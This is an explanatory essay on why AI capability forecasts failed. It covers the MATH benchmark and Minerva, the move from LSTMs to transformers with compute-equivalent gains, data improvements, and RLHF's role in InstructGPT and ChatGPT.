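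After a shift, forecasters can recover faster by starting from the latest observation instead of the old line. In the example, adding 12 points to the year 4 score gives 90 for year 5 instead of 60, which cuts the error from 36 points to 6. However, such forecasts also react to random noise. Economists who tested the Norwegian central bank's model over 12 quarters found that it did better than a method that relied only on recent changes. But when they divided the same 12 quarters into three parts and made new forecasts for each, the simpler method did best.

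### How well the analogy fits AI

Lucas's argument applies only partly to AI. The loss of a neural network does not depend on what anyone expects, and Lucas distinguished shifts caused by technological change from the ones he was describing. He also thought his critique was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, as opposed to predictions about the effects of a policy. But AI developers respond to circumstances when they decide which inputs to increase. A legal limit on training compute, for instance, would give them a reason to spend more on inference or better data, so a trend fitted before the limit might exaggerate how much the limit would slow progress. Lucas's critique is therefore more relevant to the growth of inputs than to how much each input helps.

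Clements and Hendry's theory is limited in a different way, because it deals largely with variables that tend to return to an average level or growth rate. In the British case, forecasts several quarters ahead were mostly more accurate than those for the next quarter, because the growth of money holdings returned to its old rate. AI capability has no known level to return to, and a new input may raise its growth rate for years, so a forecaster who corrects only the level can keep underestimating future capability.

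AI forecasters also have fewer observations than economists with decades of quarterly figures, so their statistical tests for breaks are weaker. But AI researchers can run experiments, such as training several small models with different amounts of R to estimate its effect before anyone spends heavily on it. Economists could not have run a similar experiment by paying interest on only half of Britain's bank accounts.

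### The MATH forecasts

A well-documented forecasting failure of this kind in AI concerns MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested several language models on it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), and the best scored 6.9%. A computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics scored 40% on a sample of the problems.

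Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and wrote that large gains would require new algorithms, so their extrapolation explicitly assumed the old methods.

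Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped to create the benchmark, then organised a contest that paid forecasters for accurate predictions. The forecasters did not have to follow a fitted trend, and they expected progress to speed up. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives their central forecasts as 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The actual result in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025.

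The timing made the miss look somewhat worse, because the record score came out on the day the first question closed. The small prizes and the website's limits on how much uncertainty forecasters could express may also have contributed to the miss. But Steinhardt had paid a separate group with a good track record about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits, and even for 2026 that group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. The contestants' forecasts were about ten points too low on MMLU but nearly four points too high on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

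The record came from Minerva, which Google researchers built by training an existing model, PaLM, further on mathematical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported MATH scores that make it possible to separate some of the inputs:

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
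| Minerva: PaLM with mathematical text added | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The old trend in model size held up fairly well. Extending the GPT-2 line to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM, which has that many parameters, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because researchers trained and tested the two models differently, but it suggests that model size contributed little to the surprise.

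Most of the gain came from inputs that had barely varied in the earlier results. Training on mathematical text added 25 points to the largest model's score. The text came to 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers, and the team kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost. Majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and the most common answer counts, added another 17 points. The extra input here was inference compute, since the largest model gave 64 answers per question.

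The effect of model size changed too. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, each tenfold increase added about 4 points for PaLM, 11 for Minerva and 14 for Minerva with voting. Part of this difference may reflect an S-curve, on which scores move slowly near zero. But the effects of the inputs were clearly not independent, unlike in the invented example, because the mathematical text helped the 540-billion-parameter model about twice as much as the 8-billion one. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain later found that scores on the hardest MATH problems rose about 17 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That slope probably also reflects better data and training methods, which newer models tend to have along with more compute.

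Forecasters had a clue that training data could make a large difference. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that extra training on mathematics problems made a model with 0.1 billion parameters perform about as well as one 130 times larger. But they also found that models became less accurate when they wrote out the steps before answering, which wrongly suggested that more thinking time would not help. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the results available in 2021 included neither successful step-by-step reasoning nor majority voting.

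The new inputs soon approached their limits. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt estimated that Minerva had already used most of the relevant text in the archive that supplied about half of its mathematical material. Voting also gave diminishing returns. With 64 answers, it reached 97% of the accuracy it could achieve with many more. Voting later became routine, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a vote over 16 answers as the baseline for other methods. Once every model in a comparison uses voting, it still raises the scores but no longer adds to their growth.

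Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether the scores still measured mathematical ability. They found little sign that Minerva had memorized the problems. However, about 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Faulty reasoning inflated pass@N more, which is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among N attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the model's pass@N was 84.5%, but the researchers could confirm only 68% after accounting for faulty reasoning.

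In the following year, the opposite error would have been to extrapolate from the boom. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the best MATH score had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month, and at that rate it would have reached 85% by June 2023. Steinhardt instead considered how much developers could still gain from each input: better ways of choosing among answers, more mathematical text, a better-trained base model, improved step-by-step reasoning and greater size. This gave a central estimate of 71%. So did a second method, which assumed that progress would continue at 60% of its recent speed, because benchmarks often improve more slowly after a large first gain. Steinhardt settled on 73%, with a one-in-three chance of a score below 66%. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the result was at the 41st percentile of this forecast, which puts it between 66% and 73%, at least 12 points below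 the extrapolated trend.

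## The move from recurrent networks to transformers

Minerva's high MATH scores came mainly from inputs that earlier developers had hardly used. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers, from 2017 onwards, instead let developers get better performance from an old input, training compute, and use far more of it on a single model. Forecasts based on a curve fitted to recurrent networks would therefore have been too pessimistic, but the size of the error depends heavily on the scale at which one compares the two designs.

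### How a recurrent network processes text

Before 2017 most language models and translation systems were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time. Its only record of the earlier text is a list of numbers of fixed length, called the hidden state. At each step it computes

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the current token, h(t−1) is the previous hidden state, and F is the same calculation every time.

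In the simplest version, each step overwrites much of the state, so information soon fades. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell, which in the usual version changes as follows:

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

Here g is new content, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell hardly changes. But small losses compound, so if f stays at 0.95, 36% of the original content is left after 20 tokens and 0.6% after 100.

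An LSTM is also slow to train, because it cannot start on the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, whereas training chips get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Developers can process several texts in parallel, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long.

### How attention works

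Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. It gives a translation system direct access to every word of the original sentence as the system produces each word of the translation. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) used attention to raise a system's score by 5.0 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrence and built the transformer, a network based on attention alone.

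In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies this list by three sets of weights to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer

1. multiplies the token's query by the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token;
2. divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key;
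3. turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total;
4. adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into tables Q, K and V, this becomes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a simplified example, the word "it" in "Maria lent Tom her bicycle and he rode it home" draws on only three earlier words, whose scores after the division by √d are 3 for "bicycle", 1 for "Tom" and 0 for "lent". Softmax gives them weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new list for "it" consists mostly of the value of "bicycle". The division keeps the scores moderate. Without it, almost all the weight could fall on one token, and training would then hardly adjust the network's weights that produced the scores.

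Each layer does this several times in parallel, using attention heads with different weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in their base model, and a version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so the researchers marked each token's position by adding a pattern of numbers to it.

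None of these calculations depends on the result at another position in the same layer, so a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. When it is trained to predict each next token, a mask gives every later token a weight of zero so that the model can't use the token it is predicting. Once trained, a transformer still generates text one token at a time. Information can also pass between any two tokens in a single step, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve it through every step in between.

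Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as the transformers did, but were worse on the later ones, where they had more preceding text to use.

The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d². When d is 512, the attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as the recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but 16 times as many for a document of 8,192.

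### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on a standard set of news articles. The table compares the transformers' English-to-German scores with those of GNMT, Google's recurrent system, and ConvS2S. ConvS2S replaced recurrence with a combination of attention and convolution, a method borrowed from image recognition. An ensemble combines several separately trained models.

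| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier ensemble with about 1/23 of the compute. The big model trained for three and a half days and scored 3.8 points higher than a single GNMT model that used the same amount of compute.

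Model size mattered more in English-to-French translation, which had eight times as many training sentences. The base model scored only 38.1, below several older systems. The big model scored 41.8 (41.0 elsewhere in the paper) and also beat the older single models.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the systems also differed in their training methods. Vaswani and colleagues also estimated compute from training time and chip speed instead of counting operations. A cleaner comparison would be between an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same text at several scales, with equally careful tuning.

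### The gain as a function of compute

The usual measure for such a comparison is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Forecasters often treat it as a single number, as Amodei does with his compute multipliers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as a function of compute. If method A with compute C performs as well as method B with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain from switching to B at that scale.

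If f is constant, the improvement helps a student with one chip as much as it helps a large company, and it shifts the whole curve sideways on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. If f grows with C, the new curve is also steeper, and a test at small scale will underestimate the benefit at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for gains from individual changes to the transformer. They changed one component at a time in a model with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, the model's typical probability for the right token is only one in 200.

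| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside the small per-token networks (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

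The researchers built a "retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original, by reversing four changes at once. Multiplying the gains from testing each change separately suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33 using fitted lines, or 2.7 using individual training curves. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. For the same reason, testing components one at a time can exaggerate their importance.

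All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9 at this loss. Based on their reading of other studies, the researchers think better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might bring the total to 76. That is still far below the 22,000 that other researchers had published for roughly the same period.

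Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach the stricter threshold of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating their curves to the scale of 2017 training runs gives a gap of about 77 times.

### Two curves that cross

With an assumed floor of 1.9, the fitted curves for loss are

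LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

where C is in FLOP. The transformer has the larger constant, which makes its loss higher when C is small, but also the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal puts the crossing near 10^13 FLOP. Solving for the compute that each design needs to reach the same loss gives

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

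where C is the LSTM's compute. The exponent 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, so it would be zero if the two curves had the same slope. As it is, the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7.24 | 7.23 | 1 |
| 10^15 | 5.82 | 5.37 | 4 |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 4.16 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 4.02 | 3.37 | 49 |
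| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

(The published constants are rounded, so they give gaps of about 7 and 25 at the two thresholds instead of 7.9 and 29.)

A researcher who compared LSTMs and transformers only at 10^13 FLOP would have found no difference. Someone who fitted a curve to LSTMs and extended it to 10^22 FLOP would have forecast a loss of 3.23, but a transformer reaches 2.68 with the same compute. An LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to reach that loss.

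By contrast, the fitted exponent for the retro transformer is 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. A curve fitted to early transformers and extended to 10^22 FLOP would miss the modern transformer's loss by only about 0.05, compared with 0.56 for the LSTM curve. On these fits, six years of improvements to the transformer would have caused a much smaller forecasting error than the switch to transformers.

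Gundlach and colleagues also treat the Chinchilla correction as an improvement whose value depends on scale. Using Hoffmann's formula, they calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice on model size. The waste is small around 10^20 FLOP but reaches a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a scale they take as typical of notable models in 2023. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

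At that scale, their reconstruction gives a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice
- 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6 from everything else, most of it mixture of experts.

Because the factors multiply, the researchers express each one's share in logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithm of the total gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

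Operation counts also leave out one of the transformer's main advantages, which is that it can process all the tokens in a text in parallel during training. A developer can therefore train one with 10^22 FLOP in a reasonable time. An LSTM trained with the same compute would have to process each text one token at a time, however many chips the developer used.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

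The evidence for the two exponents comes from very small models. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. The largest LSTM uses about 19 million of its parameters to turn tokens into vectors, leaving little more than one million for the recurrent part. The errors in Kaplan's scaling law also came from effects that were strongest in small models.

The researchers fitted their curves only to results above 10^16 FLOP. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, so they extrapolated over five orders of magnitude from roughly one order of magnitude of LSTM data. Even the 29-fold gap seems to need some extrapolation, since the fitted curve has an LSTM reaching a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The crossing point is also outside the fitted range, below 10^16 FLOP, but it is plausible because earlier work had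 found that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale.

The fits are close, with an R² of at least 0.98, but so was the fit that gave the wrong slope in the reproduction of Kaplan's set-up. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total gain is to the slopes by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the curve's constant fixed instead. The size of the total is therefore very uncertain, but in every case most of its logarithm still came from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

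The texts in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to benefit from long contexts. But the training procedure adjusted the LSTM's weights using spans of only 32 tokens, and the researchers concede that more tuning at every scale might have improved its curve. They used a single-layer LSTM because two layers did worse, and they did not test any later variants.

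One of those variants, the recurrent design xLSTM, shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. xLSTM, which can process a text in parallel during training, reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at every compute budget they tried. The best models of both kinds had similar loss at the same size, so xLSTM's advantage came mainly from needing less compute to process text, which left more for a larger model. The researchers include Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and some of them work at a company that develops xLSTM. Still, their runs are far larger than Gundlach's, and the results suggest that the old LSTM was weak because of its particular design, not because it was recurrent.

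Earlier findings on whether architecture changes scaling exponents are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and others (2017) and Bansal and others (2022), who found that exponents changed little between architectures, and some theorists think that the data mostly determines them. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that in speech modelling, too, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

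### The 22,000-fold estimate

The figure that prompted Gundlach's study comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which parameters and training data become more effective at a constant yearly rate. They did not run a controlled comparison of old and new methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Extended over the nine years from 2014, that rate gives a factor of about 22,000.

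Ho and colleagues themselves called this a naive extrapolation. None of their data showed a gain of even 10,000, and they warned that new methods might be of little use to very small models. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60, but that appears to be Hernandez and Brown's result of 61 for a translation task, which Ho's team quoted.) The estimate of 7.2 assumes that a transformer lowers the removable part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale, which rules out a steeper curve. Versions of their model with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the slope had changed.

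Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected to the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. If developers with better methods use less data because they can get by with less, the statistical fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If they use more data, the bias goes the other way. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, Whitfill got estimates of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

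Whitfill suspects that the estimated rate of progress is too high, because Ho's fit gives an exponent for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. That difference would make the estimate about nine times too high. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction can hardly be right for the estimate as a whole, because dividing the logarithm of 22,000 by nine leaves a total gain of about threefold, less than the transformer alone is likely to have provided. It is still plausible that the estimate is too high. Ho called the criticism potentially devastating in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, and also objected there to the length of Gundlach's extrapolation.

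Gundlach's estimate of 3,360 is closer to Ho's 22,000 than the small-scale experiments were, but there is no agreed explanation for the remaining factor of 6.5. An earlier version of Gundlach's paper extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP and had a total of more than 20,000. Because the total changed so much between versions, its earlier near match with Ho's figure was not strong confirmation of either.

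### How the baseline changes the measured rate

If nobody had improved the transformer after 2017 but developers had trained it with more compute every year, its gain over the LSTM would still have grown, on the fitted curves, from 49-fold at 10^19 FLOP to 340-fold at 10^22. Measuring progress against the LSTM would therefore show a sevenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that much of Ho's trend comes from this effect.

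Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers of increasing size. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so by that measure it doesn't grow at all. Both figures are correct. Forecasters who multiply growth in compute by a rate of algorithmic progress measured against an old baseline should therefore not assume that algorithmic progress will continue if compute stops growing.

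The twofold gain in this example may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put the gain from mixture of experts at sevenfold with 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold with 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute, so mixture of experts may be another change that looks minor in small tests.

Such changes are hard to recognise early, but they become easier to recognise as compute budgets grow. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers would notice. If that is typical, growth in compute helps researchers discover new methods and makes those methods more valuable.

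### Gains from better data

Gundlach's experiments all used the same collection of web text, so they could not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable. The newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

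All the recipes used transformers, so the small gain from recipes is consistent with Gundlach's finding that changes to the transformer after 2017 saved little compute. Patel and Han doubt that compute savings are the right measure of those changes, many of which kept very large training runs stable and fast. They also expect careful text filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text. The result for data may therefore not hold at the scales that matter most to forecasters.

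Better data probably explains some progress that the transformer cannot. According to the Epoch AI essay, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. An improvement that helps more as compute grows would have contributed little extra that year, while better data could have raised performance with the same compute.

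## Human feedback and the change from text prediction to useful answers

Transformers and better training text made models better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave them a different objective, to produce answers that people prefer. It used little compute and improved the models in a way that nobody could have predicted from a loss curve.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

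The method comes from research on video games and simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Someone has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like doing a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements instead of a formula to reward a program. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. The raters saw less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviours such as a backflip.

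To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 means that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, a difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. The reward model is trained to minimize

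loss = −average of ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Like the pretraining loss, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

### From summaries to instructions

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their score by about five percentage points. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their results do not show how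 much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from the extra human effort.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask for. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps to produce the InstructGPT models.

1. Demonstrations: contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
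2. Comparisons: for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers used them to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning: the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

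The third step maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from step 1 gives to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model. If the new model is 20 times as likely to write a certain answer as the old one was, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 (an invented value) the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers similar to the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the answers change. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is called the KL divergence.

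Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by adding to the objective a third term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well.

In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of the test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They were also similar with raters who had produced none of the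 training data. Still, preference is a noisy measure, since raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The feedback stages needed very little compute compared with pretraining:

| Stage (175 billion parameters) | Compute (petaflop-days) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

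### The forecast that failed

The scaling laws for loss still held after models were trained on human feedback, but a lower loss was no longer a reliable sign of a more useful model. OpenAI had trained both the 1.3-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, for which Hoffmann's formula gives losses of about 2.26 and 2.00. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to different text. A forecaster who predicted both losses perfectly and expected people to prefer the model with the lower loss would have been wrong, because people preferred the smaller model once it had been trained on feedback.

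That assumption was reasonable as long as developers trained every model only to predict text. Stiennon and colleagues had already found signs that it would not last. Pretraining is meant to raise the probability a model gives to text, and they tested whether the probability a supervised model gave to a summary predicted which summary people preferred. On summaries by feedback-trained models, it did no better than chance, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Using a larger supervised model did not reliably help.

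In InstructGPT's first step, loss and usefulness even moved in opposite directions. The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but raters liked its answers better after more passes.

Benchmarks were also a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Classification and question answering are common in benchmarks because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two large collections of benchmark tasks, raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

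Size still mattered among models trained with human feedback. In the summary experiments, the model with 6.7 billion parameters clearly beat the one with 1.3 billion. In the economists' terms, this looks like a shift in level, because the old inputs continued to help but from a higher starting point.

### What the gain was worth in compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted the benefits of post-training into compute-equivalent gains, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues later used for the transformer. They found that fine-tuning on demonstrations improved InstructGPT's ratings more than making the model 30 times larger, and that the later feedback training improved them more than making it another 130 times larger. Multiplying the two figures gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900.

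Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic because it measures exactly what the training was meant to improve. The gain was above 130 on three benchmarks, one for truthfulness and two for summaries, but there was no gain on many others.

Very large gains can also be misleading for a mathematical reason. If tenfold compute adds s points to a score and an improvement adds G points, then

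compute-equivalent gain = 10^(G/s)

One of the methods they reviewed, a program that lets a model explore many possible actions, added 39 points on a question-answering test where tenfold compute added about 15, which gives a gain of about 400. But as the improvement from tenfold compute approaches zero, the formula gives an enormous gain for even a modest improvement from the method. A similar calculation for Minerva with majority voting on MATH gives 1.2 million, and the researchers doubted that their model of scaling was adequate there. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 may likewise reflect how little extra pretraining helped GPT-3 to follow instructions as much as it reflects the benefit of RLHF.

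Human feedback was one of many improvements that required little additional training compute. Most of those in the survey had a gain of more than 5 on at least some tasks, and many had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. The survey gives a figure of 0.31% for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's figures in the table above add up to 1.8%. Some improvements used more compute at inference instead. In one method, a second model picked the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, which gave a gain of more than 26 but required about 200 times as much compute per answer. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed nearly all of these improvements.

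### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In October 2025 Altman said it had 800 million weekly users.

RLHF cannot have been the only cause of ChatGPT's popularity. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT models became the default in January 2022, after being available to developers in a test version for more than a year. They attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, which was free, needed no programming, and ran on a newer base model. Vedder attributes ChatGPT's popularity to people being able to talk to it as they would to a human.

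A base model would be unlikely to succeed in that role, though. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced several more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### New abilities or better access

Those who doubt that this was a paradigm shift argue that RLHF only brings out abilities the base model already had. OpenAI said the method "unlocks" GPT-3's existing abilities, and argued that training with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining could teach the model little new. Davidson and colleagues' figures also support this view, since a well-chosen prompt, which changes no weights, improved GPT-3's ratings more than making the model 130 times larger did.

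GPT-4's exam results also fit this view. OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual scores moved in both directions, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 72.5% to 66.2% in art history. But multiple-choice exams are a weak measure of RLHF's value, because they barely test the skills it teaches, such as holding a conversation or writing a usable report.

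*LIMA* (2023) stated the sceptical view as the "superficial alignment hypothesis": a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use. If so, later training should need relatively few examples, and fine-tuning on 1,000 did produce a model that followed instructions well.

The opposing view is that users had lacked access to the models' abilities. People get little use from an ability they cannot reach, so a forecast of what AI will do in practice has to include whatever makes the ability usable.

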